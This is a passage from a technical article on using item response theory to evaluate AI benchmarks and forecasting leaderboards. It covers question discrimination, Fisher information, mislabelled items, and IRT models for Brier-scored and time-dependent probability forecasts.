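Here θ is the respondent's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Skill and difficulty are on the same scale, and a respondent whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts often set the respondents' average skill to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), which is a straight line in θ.

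Plotted against skill, P is an S-shaped curve. A higher b moves the curve to the right, so respondents need more skill for the same chance of success. A higher a makes the curve steeper. Between one unit of skill below b and one unit above it, the chance of a correct answer rises from 12% to 88% if a is 2, but only from 38% to 62% if a is 0.5. Some versions of the model add a floor, for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and a ceiling, for questions that even very strong respondents sometimes get wrong.

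Nobody knows the skills or the question properties, so the software must estimate both from the table of answers. One standard procedure starts with a rough guess at each respondent's skill, such as the number of correct answers. It finds the a and b that best fit each question given those skills, re-estimates the skills using those values, and repeats both steps.

The procedure fails on questions like Q1 and Q3. Every system got Q1 right, so the fit keeps improving as b falls, and the data don't constrain a. Q3 splits the systems perfectly into strong and weak, so the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, and a grows without limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes both failures, which are common when few systems take the test. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, fitted the model to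 the answers of 29 language models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The fit gave between 14% and 26% of the questions a discrimination above 5, depending on the random starting point, and the researchers capped those values at 5.

### How much one answer says about skill

Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of a respondent's skill. Write X = 1 for a correct answer and X = 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P). The slope of P with respect to skill is aP(1 − P), so the derivative of the log-likelihood simplifies to

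a(X − P).

This is how hard the answer pulls the skill estimate up or down. A correct answer pulls it up more if the model expected a wrong one, and every pull is stronger if a is high. At the true skill the pulls average zero, and their variance is the Fisher information:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

| Distance between skill and difficulty | Information if a = 2 | Information if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
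| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.037 |

Information from independent answers adds up, and the standard error of the skill estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses this formula to decide when to end a test. A standard error of 0.2 requires total information of 25. Reaching that total takes 25 questions with a = 2 if their difficulty matches the respondent's skill exactly, but about 350 if they are all two units too easy or too hard. With a = 0.5, it takes 400 perfectly matched questions.

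Difficulty determines where on the skill scale a question best tells systems apart, and discrimination determines how sharply it does so there. A question with high discrimination can be less informative than one with low discrimination when its difficulty is far from the systems' skill level. When skill and difficulty are three units apart, the question with a = 0.5 gives almost four times as much information as the one with a = 2.

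Harder questions don't necessarily discriminate better. In Sharma and colleagues' data, engineering questions had the highest median difficulty (1.65) but the lowest median discrimination (0.77). Computer science questions were among the easiest, with a median difficulty of about 0.10, and had the highest median discrimination (2.63). In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a study of school exercises, every language model did worse than chance at judging which questions better separate strong students from weak ones. The best model got 46.9% right. The researchers suspect that the models mistook difficulty for discrimination.

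### Negative discrimination

If a is negative, the curve slopes downwards and stronger respondents are less likely to give the answer that counts as correct. Q5 in the invented example behaves this way. Likely causes are a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, or a question that misleads only well-informed respondents.

Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched for such questions among 20,986 from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. After dropping questions with tied or unanimous answers, they fitted each of the remaining 19,164 twice, once assuming that an arbitrarily strong model would always agree with the answer key and once assuming that it never would. The second fit was better for 874 questions (5%).

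To check these questions, Land and Bikel gave GPT-5.4 the arguments of models on both sides. It judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model, so a mistake that strong models share could make both the statistical test and this check wrong. Still, many of the errors in the questions are obvious on inspection. For example, one question asks for the determinant of 7A when the determinant of the matrix A is −1. The answer key gives −49, which is right only if A is two-by-two, and the question doesn't state its size.

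A question with a tempting wrong option can produce the same pattern in the data as one with a wrong answer key. The method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions accepted only if two expert validators answered them correctly. On these 6, weaker models seemed to guess almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not as proof that its key is wrong.

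The method also needs many respondents. When it used answers from all 114 models, 98 of the 100 questions it ranked as most suspicious were mislabelled, leaving aside matters of taste. The share fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

A question with high discrimination can still be flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, found higher discrimination on questions with shortcuts or several writing flaws than on questions without them. If the answer options contain a giveaway, a question can separate systems very well by their ability to spot it rather than by the ability the question was meant to test.

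### How many benchmark questions separate the leading models

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted an IRT model with a floor and a ceiling to the answers of twelve language models, including four deliberately weak ones, on 41,871 questions from 11 widely used benchmarks. Question difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had estimated skills well above 3.0. By the formula above, if a is 2, a question whose difficulty is two units below a model's skill gives 93% less information about that model than one whose difficulty matches it.

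They then picked 1,000 questions by different criteria and compared the resulting rankings of the strong models with a ranking based on human preferences. Agreement is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Questions used | Agreement with human preferences, strong models only |
|---|---|
| All questions | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.38 |
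| 1,000 with the highest Fisher information | 0.90 |

The questions with the highest discrimination separated weak models from strong ones, but the strong models all had nearly the same scores on them. An organiser who wants to compare leading systems should therefore consider how much information a question provides at those systems' skill level, as well as its discrimination.

A reanalysis makes it harder to say how many of the questions are useless. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) refitted the model to part of the same data, covering 29,309 questions. At the best AI model's estimated skill, 88.0% of the questions had almost no Fisher information (less than 0.0001). But twelve AI models are too few to pin down each question's difficulty, and averaging over that uncertainty lowered the share to 6.5%. Results from twelve models can't show which questions are useless. A question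 above the cut-off isn't necessarily good either, because the cut-off is only a ten-thousandth of what a well-placed question with a = 2 provides. The AI models' skills were just as uncertain, and only 2 of the 66 pairs were clearly separated. Choosing questions by information also didn't reliably beat choosing them at random, although the target here was the ranking from the full question set instead of human preferences.

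Simple counts avoid these modelling problems. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* reports a test of twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models answered the same 143 questions correctly, and none answered another 5 correctly, so 36.5% of the questions did not distinguish between any of the models.

Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite problem. All 29 models in Sharma and colleagues' study failed 85 of the 513 questions (16.6%), and the test measured the strongest models' skill less precisely. A question that every model fails may be very hard, in which case it could become useful as models improve, or it may have a wrong answer key and never become useful. Wrong keys are a real possibility, since *HLE-Verified* (2026), a recheck of the whole exam, confirmed only 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

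Even good questions stop separating the best systems as systems improve. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), Vania, Htut and colleagues measured the slope of each question's curve at the skill of the best model then available. HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, was among the three of 29 datasets with the most room to separate future models. Zhou and colleagues now list it among the datasets that have become comparatively easy.

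A question that every leading model gets right may still provide evidence about skill, because marking an answer correct ignores how the model reached it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had language models compare transcripts of correctly solved, easy questions and used the verdicts to predict skill on harder ones. The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every new model was as skilled as the average earlier one. On mathematics, however, the method badly underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, by two to three units of skill.

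### When the answers are probabilities

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so none of the three classical indices applies to it directly. An organiser could count every forecast on the correct side of 50% as a correct answer, but a system that forecasts 51% would then score the same as one that forecasts 99%.

This shortcut creates a further problem for the logistic model, which assumes that enough skill brings the chance of a correct answer close to 100%. If an event has a 70% probability, even a perfect forecaster who predicts Yes is right only 70% of the time. On a fair coin toss, everyone has a 50% chance of being right. If the systems guessed independently, about half would be correct, and the share correct would make the question look moderately difficult.

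The coin toss also shows why P(1 − P) is useful in the Fisher information, even though p(1 − p) was only noise in the comparison of two forecasters. Fisher information is the squared slope of the expected result with respect to skill, divided by the variance of the result. On an exam question, P changes fastest with skill when it is near 50%, and the steeper slope more than offsets the extra variance. A coin toss has the same variance but no slope, because skill doesn't change the chance of calling it correctly.

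Using Brier scores instead of right-or-wrong scoring keeps the detail in the forecasts, but chance can then reverse the sign of a question's discrimination. Suppose an event has a 10% probability, and skilled systems forecast 10% while unskilled ones forecast 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the skilled systems score 0.01 and the others 0.09, so the question shows positive discrimination, as it should. If it does happen, the skilled systems score 0.81 and the others 0.49, so the question shows negative discrimination even though its wording and resolution are sound. An audit like Land and Bikel's would flag it for review, along with many other questions whose outcomes were genuinely surprising.

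Testing more systems on an exam question gives a better estimate of its discrimination because each answer is a new observation, but all the systems answering a forecasting question share one outcome. If an event with a true probability of 10% happens, weaker systems that overestimated its probability score better than stronger systems that said 10%. The question's estimated discrimination then has the wrong sign, and testing a hundred more systems won't correct it. An IRT model for forecasts therefore has to separate a question's discrimination from the luck of its single outcome.

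## Item response models for probability forecasts

In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) adapted item response theory to probability forecasts by rounding the probabilities, so that each question has only six possible Brier scores. They tested the model on data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world politics that began in 2011.

### From a forecast to a skill estimate

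The model rounds every forecast to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. After the question resolves, it uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 40% for an event that doesn't happen therefore counts as 60% and scores 0.16.

For a forecaster with skill θ, the probability of getting the score s is proportional to

exp(a(1 − s)(θ − b − ρₛ)).

Dividing by the sum over all six scores makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in the logistic model, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The correction ρₛ lets some scores be more common than others. It has one value for each score, the same for every question.

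One extra unit of skill multiplies the odds of a perfect score, relative to the worst score, by eᵃ. That is a factor of 20 if a is 3, but only 1.35 if a is 0.3. For an illustrative event that Bo and colleagues use, with a = 3 and b = −1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Probability given to the actual outcome | Brier score | Skill −1 | Skill 0 | Skill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
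| 20% | 0.64 | 9% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 0.36 | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 24% | 32% | 34% |
| 100% | 0 | 29% | 43% | 51% |
| Expected Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

If a were 0.3 instead of 3, the expected score would improve much less with skill, from 0.35 to 0.28.

To estimate a forecaster's skill, the software looks for the θ that makes their scores most likely. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is

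Σaⱼ(Eⱼ(θ) − sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the forecaster's Brier score on question j and Eⱼ(θ) is the score that the model predicts for someone with skill θ. This has the same form as a(X − P) for exam questions. Apart from a slight pull towards the average, which comes from the prior, the estimate is the θ at which this sum is zero. Forecasters who answered the same questions therefore rank in the order of Σaⱼsⱼ, the sum of their Brier scores weighted by each question's discrimination.

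Weighting questions by discrimination can reverse a ranking. Suppose one question has a discrimination of 4 and another has 0.5. Forecaster A scores 0.04 on the first and 0.64 on the second, while forecaster B scores 0.36 and 0.16. B has the better unweighted average, 0.26 to A's 0.34. But A's weighted sum is 4 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.48 and B's is 1.52, so the model ranks A higher.

Eⱼ(θ) corrects for difficulty when forecasters answer different questions, because someone who picked easy questions needs better scores to reach the same ability estimate. A two-way fixed effects model, which estimates one effect for each forecaster and one for each question, also corrects for difficulty but gives every question the same weight.

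### Results from forecasting tournaments

Participants in the Good Judgment Project chose which events to forecast, so the full data are missing about two thirds of the possible pairs of forecaster and event. Bo and colleagues began with 241 very active forecasters and 157 yes-or-no events, with only 8% of pairs missing. Forecasters could also update their forecasts, and the model treats each update as an independent observation. There were 88,540 observations, or about 2.6 for each forecaster and event.

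The estimated discriminations ranged from 0.04 to 10.43, with a mean of 2.29. The most discriminating event therefore counts about 260 times as much as the least discriminating one.

The sample included 91 superforecasters, and the model separated them from the other 150 forecasters more clearly than plain Brier scores did. Bo and colleagues measured the separation with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and reported 2.09 for the model's estimates and 1.55 for Brier scores. Some separation was inevitable, because the organisers had picked the superforecasters by their Brier scores in the same tournament. The size of the model's advantage is also uncertain, since the averages and standard deviations they report imply values of about 2.3 and 1.9. In a larger sample of 393 forecasters and 244 events, they report 2.17 and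 1.56, and there the averages and standard deviations imply a similar gap.

Predicting new results is a stricter test. Of the 241 forecasters, 130 took part in the tournament's fourth year. The model's estimates from the first three years explained 39% of the variance in their fourth-year Brier scores, and plain Brier scores from those years explained 37%. An earlier IRT model by Merkle and colleagues, in which difficulty changes over time, explained 7%. With 130 people, a lead of two percentage points over plain Brier scores could easily be chance, although Bo and colleagues call their estimate the dominant predictor.

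In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found a larger advantage in a later US government tournament. They included all the questions, whereas the earlier IRT studies had used only the most popular ones. Their version of the model also accounts for the timing of each forecast. After 80 questions had resolved, they predicted how accurate 216 forecasters would be on the remaining 108. All their predictions also used the forecasters' activity, test results and background.

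| Measure of past skill | Differences in later accuracy explained | Correlation between skill in the first and second half |
|---|---|---|
| IRT, with discrimination weights | 57% | 0.36 |
| Adjusted for difficulty and timing, equal weights | 41% | 0.40 |
| Simple standardised average | 34% | 0.36 |

The IRT estimates predicted later accuracy best, although the three measures did about equally well when few questions had resolved. However, when Himmelstein and colleagues estimated skill separately from the first 94 questions and the last 94, the IRT estimates were no more stable than the others (last column).

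Bo and colleagues also tested how well the model estimates skill when forecasts are missing. They simulated 300 forecasters, deleted some of their forecasts and compared the estimated skills with the true ones. The correlation was 0.97 with complete data, 0.88 with 80% of the forecasts missing at random, and 0.85 when weaker forecasters skipped more questions. They used the same model to simulate the scores and to analyse them, so this shows only that the estimation works if the model is right.

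The weights were less stable in real data. Bo and colleagues' two samples shared 87 events, and the two sets of discrimination estimates for these events correlated at 0.70, although the outcomes and most of the forecasters were the same. The skill estimates correlated at 0.92.

### Surprising outcomes and low discrimination

The model fit worst for events with surprising outcomes. For each event, Bo and colleagues compared the number of forecasts in each of the six bins with the number the model predicted. They also noted whether the outcome kept the status quo, as it did when Gazprom did not announce a cut in its gas exports to Ukraine by March 2014.

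The model fitted 22 events poorly, with a correlation below 0.7 between predicted and observed numbers. These were 13 of the 32 events that broke the status quo, 7 of the 120 that kept it, and 2 that Bo and colleagues could not classify. Their average discrimination was 0.3, compared with about 2.6 for the other events.

Bo and colleagues conclude that some events are inherently unpredictable "black swans", which cannot separate good forecasters from bad ones. If they are right, questions about those events should get a low weight, but bad luck for the skilled forecasters would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example of an event with a 10% chance, skilled forecasters who say 10% beat unskilled ones who say 30% by 0.04 on average, but lose by 0.32 if the event happens.

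The model cannot represent a loss of this kind because its prior allows only positive discriminations, so the closest it can get is a value near zero. Unless the difficulty is extreme, such a value makes the six scores about equally likely, whereas forecasts for a surprising event cluster near the wrong end. Luck could therefore explain both the low discrimination and the poor fit. Each event happened only once, so we cannot tell from the data how many of the 13 were unpredictable.

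The model's margins of error don't reveal the problem either, because the model estimates each event's difficulty and discrimination from scores that already reflect the outcome. The margins show how uncertain the skill estimates are given what happened, but not how much those estimates would change if some events had turned out differently.

### Weights that reward overconfidence

If weights depend on outcomes, the weighted Brier score is no longer proper. Suppose a question gets weight w₁ if it resolves Yes and w₀ if it resolves No. A forecast f for an event with probability p then has an expected weighted score of

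w₁p(1 − f)² + w₀(1 − p)f²,

which is lowest when f = w₁p/(w₁p + w₀(1 − p)). This equals p only if the two weights are the same.

If p is 10% and a surprising Yes gets a tenth of the weight of a No, the forecast with the best expected score is 1.1%. The table compares an honest forecaster with one who says 1%.

| Forecast for a 10% event | Expected Brier score, equal weights | Expected score if a Yes gets a tenth of the weight |
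|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.010 |

The exaggerated forecast scores better once a Yes gets less than about 52% of the weight of a No. A leaderboard that gives surprising outcomes low weights will therefore favour systems that push small probabilities towards zero.

In the Good Judgment data, this distortion was probably not severe, because the weighted estimates predicted later unweighted scores about as well as plain Brier scores did. But those weights came from hundreds of forecasters of widely varying skill. Leading AI systems differ much less in skill, so a small distortion could change their ranking.

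### Forecasts of quantities

Recent work on human forecasters avoids part of the problem by asking for quantities instead of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. In a quantile forecast of food inflation, for example, a forecaster might give five numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* found in simulations that skill could be measured with fewer quantile questions than probability questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test for people that includes real-world forecasting questions, and reports that the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

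Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, fitted an IRT model to quantile forecasts from this test. They express each answer as a signed error, the forecast minus the true value, divided by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values. A forecast one standard deviation too low has a signed error of −1. The errors on question i then follow a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, and

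centre = bᵢ + Q × dᵢ, spread = σᵢ/exp(aᵢθ).

Here bᵢ is an error that all forecasters share, Q is a constant for each of the five quantiles, and dᵢ sets the distance between the quantiles. σᵢ is the difficulty and aᵢ is the discrimination. Each extra unit of skill reduces the spread by 63% if aᵢ is 1 and by 18% if aᵢ is 0.2.

If food prices jump unexpectedly and everyone's forecast is one standard deviation too low, the shared error bᵢ becomes −1 and nobody's skill estimate falls. Any change in the true value shifts every forecaster's error by the same amount, and bᵢ absorbs the shift. The skill estimates therefore depend on the outcome only through the priors and the removal of extreme answers.

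The skill estimates depend on how close a person's forecasts are to the group's. Setti and colleagues point out that the estimate is highest when each of a person's answers equals the model's expected forecast for that question. This worked well for the 1,194 people in their study, whose estimated skill in some waves of questions predicted their accuracy in others. But someone who disagreed with the group and was right would get a low estimate. That is a serious drawback for AI evaluation, where organisers particularly want to notice a new system that forecasts better than all the existing ones.

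Discrimination was hard to estimate even with so many people. When Setti and colleagues checked whether question properties changed over a month, they fixed every aᵢ at 1, because stable estimates would have required a larger sample. In companion slides, they add that the model provides a way to calculate how informative each question is, but using this in practice is less straightforward than in ordinary testing.

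### Prophet Arena's IRT score

Prophet Arena has applied a variant of Bo and colleagues' model to AI systems. Li (2025) explains in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* that the software can use Brier scores without sorting them into bins. It can rank systems by their fitted skill or by their discrimination-weighted Brier scores.

Li reports that the two rankings correlate highly and takes this as a sign that the method is robust. But in Bo and colleagues' original model, both rankings come from the same weighted sum when all systems answer the same questions, so they would agree even if the weights were due to luck.

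Prophet Arena kept the unweighted Brier score as its default because it is easy to interpret and robust. Li says that the IRT model needs more events and more language models, and that Prophet Arena might switch to a weighted score once it has enough data. The post reports no estimates of discrimination or skill.

The project's later paper, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), doesn't fill the gap. It evaluated 23 language models, counting different settings of the same model separately, on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Its full results table ranks the models by Brier score, calibration and betting returns, but doesn't include an IRT score.

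### Few systems, many of them alike

Yang and colleagues' results show why the weights would be hard to estimate. Fifteen of the 23 models had Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.198, most with 95% confidence intervals between ±0.005 and ±0.008. Estimating an event's discrimination means measuring how scores change with skill, and these fifteen models vary very little in skill.

The 23 models are also far from independent. Three are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. All 23 received the same market prices and the same news, which a search agent running GPT-4o had collected. If the agent missed an important article, none of the models received it.

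More data from the same models would not solve this. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that uncertainty about questions' properties was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents. If this holds for as few as 23 respondents, the uncertainty would be about three times as large with 23 as with Bo and colleagues' 241 forecasters. Asking one model the same question repeatedly can reduce the noise in its answers but, as Takayama and Shimizu note, doesn't add independent respondents.

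The properties of exam questions are easier to estimate when respondents give probabilities. In one simulation, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 respondents whose answers were marked right or wrong. Adding 50 respondents who gave probabilities improved the estimates slightly more than adding another 100 of the original kind. The benefit is smaller in forecasting, because all respondents are scored on the same outcome, which is partly luck, and more precise answers don't reduce that luck.

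Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which standard IRT software was made: there are fewer respondents and far more questions, and the respondents' skills may be skewed or clustered.

Clusters can come from model families. Takayama and Shimizu analysed MMLU results from 6,544 model entries. In one subject, models derived from Mistral's formed a separate band in a plot of estimated skill against average score. The band almost disappeared when they weighted the questions by discrimination. They explain that this result follows from the algebra of the item response model, so it doesn't show that the families have become comparable. If most of the systems in a forecasting evaluation come from one family, a question's discrimination mainly reflects what separates strong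 and weak members of that family.

Bo and colleagues' model also works poorly when systems agree. Apart from the small corrections ρₛ, the exponent in its formula rises or falls steadily from the worst score to the best, so the most likely score is almost always at or near one of the two ends. Suppose an event has about a 50% chance of happening, and twenty systems all forecast about 50%. They would all get middle scores, but no combination of difficulty and discrimination makes those scores the most likely, so the discrimination estimate for that event would mean little.

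### One skill or several

Bo and colleagues' model assumes that a single skill determines performance on every question. If questions require different skills, the fitted skill mostly reflects the one that most of them require. Sports made up 76% of Prophet Arena's events. A question that separates systems very well by their understanding of central banks could get a low discrimination because systems that are good at sports are not especially good at central banks.

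The evidence on whether a second skill matters is mixed. Yang and colleagues rebalanced their data so that sports made up only a quarter of the events, and the ranking of their five main models stayed the same. But those five range widely in skill, from GPT-5 at 0.179 to Llama 4 Scout at 0.230 on the original mix, and a second skill would matter more among systems that are nearly equal overall.

On other tests, the number of skills measured depends on the subject. Takayama and Shimizu found that one underlying dimension explained 64% of the variation in models' answers for high-school psychology, but 26% for abstract algebra, where a second dimension was more than half as strong as the first. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* identifies three separate abilities across eight safety benchmarks with 192 models.

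In high-school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero and would get no weight. Mathematics was among the hardest subjects for these models, so some of those questions may become useful for comparing stronger models.

The weights also change what the score means. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different skill estimates if they fail on questions with different discriminations. An organiser who cares equally about all 1,000 forecasting questions in a set has a reason to weight them equally, even if some separate systems poorly.

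### Making the weights more reliable

Researchers usually pull uncertain estimates towards a common average. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) does this in a study of student exams, using a hierarchical model that estimates from all the questions how much discriminations usually vary. Suppose discriminations average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and one question's estimate is 6 with a standard error of 2. The combined estimate is 2 + 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 2.8. Bo and colleagues' prior is much weaker, with a standard deviation of 5 around zero, and would reduce the same estimate only to about 5.2.

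This works only if the standard error accounts for chance in how the question resolved, which it doesn't in an ordinary IRT fit. With several hundred respondents, the standard error is small, so the model barely corrects the estimate, even though the question has only one outcome. An analyst would have to add the missing uncertainty separately.

Another safeguard is to test the weights on new questions, as Bo and colleagues did with the fourth year of the tournament and Himmelstein and colleagues did with the last 108 questions. Testing them only on new systems is not enough. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a check in which researchers fitted IRT models to 80% of the language models and tested them on the other 20%. That is a fair test for exam questions, but in forecasting the remaining 20% of systems are scored on the same outcomes, so a question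 that looked highly discriminating by luck will look that way for them too.

Organisers can't test a single question's discrimination on new questions, however, because it belongs to that question alone. They can test the discrimination of a class of similar questions, such as whether a monthly economic statistic will exceed a given level. For the 10% event, luck gives the skilled forecasters' advantage a standard deviation of 0.12, three times its expected value of 0.04. Averaging over 100 independent events of the same kind reduces the standard deviation to 0.012, which is small enough to measure the advantage. ForecastBench generates many questions from the same templates, so it could collect that many outcomes for some classes within a few rounds, although it would need more if the outcomes were correlated.

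Estimating weights by class also restores the incentive to forecast honestly. If organisers calculate the weights from earlier rounds and fix them before the next round's questions resolve, a surprising outcome can no longer reduce its own question's weight, and the weighted Brier score is proper again. They would need to update the weights between rounds, because a class that separates this year's systems may not separate next year's. They would also need to define the classes by features known in advance, such as the topic, the event's estimated probability and the time until resolution.

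## How the time to resolution changes what a question measures

Organisers always know roughly how long a question has left when they ask it. The time left affects how difficult the question is and which skills it tests. With 200 days to go, forecasters mainly need to judge how much could still change. With two days to go, most of the evidence is public, and the main task is to find the latest news.

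### One question at 200, 20 and 2 days

Suppose a question asks whether a currency will be worth more on a certain date than it was 400 days earlier. Its value moves up or down at random every day. Forecaster A knows today's value and the usual size of the daily moves. Forecaster B also knows the usual size of the moves, but works from a value that is five days old and allows for the extra uncertainty. Forecaster C knows today's value but thinks the daily moves are half their actual size, which makes C overconfident.

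If the daily moves follow a normal distribution, A's expected Brier score with h days left is arccos(1 − h/400)/(2π). The table shows this score, how much worse B and C score on average, and how many independent questions of this kind are needed to tell each apart from A with 80% power.

| Days left | A's expected Brier score | B's extra loss (old news) | Questions needed for B | C's extra loss (poor judgement) | Questions needed for C |
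|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.167 | 0.002 | 2,900 | 0.013 | 440 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.006 | 960 | 0.004 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 350 | 0.001 | 4,100 |

With 200 days to resolution, C is clearly the worst of the three, and five-day-old news hardly matters. With two days left, B is the worst, and C's misjudgement hardly matters because the value has little time to move. The order in which an organiser ranks B and C therefore depends on which of these horizons they test.

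A few days of news can also make real market prices more accurate. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared market prices for 3,175 resolved ForecastBench questions on the day forecasts were due and ten days earlier. The later prices had a Brier score of 0.077, and the earlier prices had a score of 0.084.

ForecastBench's dataset questions reward up-to-date information in the same way. The prompts include a value for the statistic, but it is usually ten days old by the date forecasts are due, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* If a question resolves seven days after the due date, a system that relies on the prompt has to forecast 17 days of change, while one that looks up the latest value has to forecast only seven. If the statistic moves at random like the currency, the first system's uncertainty is 56% larger. For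 a question that resolves a year after the due date, it is only 1.4% larger.

AI systems that are good at judgement are not always good at research. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), Wang, Wang and Deng used 287 questions to test agents built on eight language models. A model's accuracy without search was only weakly related to how much it gained from search (a rank correlation of 0.24), while the number of pages it read per question predicted the gain well (0.83). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than the average model. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. But if judgement and research are largely separate skills, questions that are about to resolve may rank AI systems differently from questions with months to go.

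### A model in which questions become easier

*Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2016) builds the time to resolution into an item response model. In that model, a question's easiness changes from day to day, whereas the model of Bo and colleagues gives each question a single difficulty.

The model uses the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, converted to a probit. A probit is the point on a standard normal distribution that has the given probability below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The model for one forecast is

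probit = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)exp(−b₂t) + λθ + e.

Here t is the number of days until the question expires. The question's easiness is b₀ when resolution is very far away and b₁ at the moment of resolution. It moves from b₀ to b₁ at a rate b₂, which is the same for all questions. The forecaster's skill is θ, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, λ is the effect of one unit of skill on this question, and e is random noise. A question's discrimination is λ divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

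As an invented example, take a question with b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1.5, b₂ = 0.03 and λ = 0.5. The remaining distance to the final easiness, seen from far away, shrinks as an exponential curve: at 23 days before resolution, the question has covered half of it. Without noise, forecasters give these probabilities to the outcome that occurs:

| Days left | Skill −1 | Skill 0 | Skill 1 | Gap in Brier score between skill −1 and skill 1 |
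|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31% | 50% | 69% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 63% | 79% | 91% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 82% | 92% | 97% | 0.03 |

The gap in Brier scores shrinks by more than 90% because of how the model is built. Easiness is the only parameter that depends on time. Since λ is fixed over time, one unit of skill moves the probit by the same amount at every horizon. The model therefore can't describe someone like forecaster B, whose disadvantage grows as resolution approaches, and fitting it to data can't show whether discrimination changes with the horizon.

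Merkle and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts that 241 very active Good Judgment Project participants made on 133 two-outcome questions between September 2011 and April 2013. All but one of the questions became easier as resolution approached. Of three randomly chosen questions they plotted, the easiest and hardest at 80 days before resolution were about equally easy at the end.

The results are least reliable for long horizons. The researchers rescaled time to help the software converge, which left few data points far from resolution. They warn that this makes b₀ harder to estimate accurately.

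To test the model, they deleted 30% of the forecasts at random and used it to predict them from the rest. The model explained 43% of the variance in the deleted forecasts. A model with only question effects explained about 15%, and one with only forecaster effects about 5%. These comparisons support the full model, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from including time, because neither simpler model combines question and forecaster effects.

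Allowing for time also seemed to help estimate skill when a forecaster had made few forecasts. The researchers estimated each person's skill from ten forecasts and again from 66 others. The two estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the item response model, 0.59 with Brier scores standardised for each question, and 0.48 with plain Brier scores. But these correlations only test whether each measure is consistent, and a consistent measure can still measure the wrong thing. In Bo and colleagues' comparison, the item response model predicted forecasters' later accuracy much less well than plain Brier scores did.

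One likely reason is that the model gives a lot of credit for confident forecasts that turn out right and penalises confident mistakes only lightly. Its skill estimates had a rank correlation of −0.84 with forecasters' median Brier scores but only −0.43 with their mean Brier scores, which a few bad mistakes can greatly worsen. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not a proper score. An organiser could use their curve to describe how questions become easier and still rank systems with a proper scoring rule.

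### What happens to AI systems at different horizons

ForecastBench varies the time to resolution by keeping the forecast date fixed and asking about several resolution dates. In the design Karger and colleagues describe, a system gives eight probabilities for each dataset question, for outcomes 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days later. Prophet Arena instead asks for new forecasts of the same event as it approaches.

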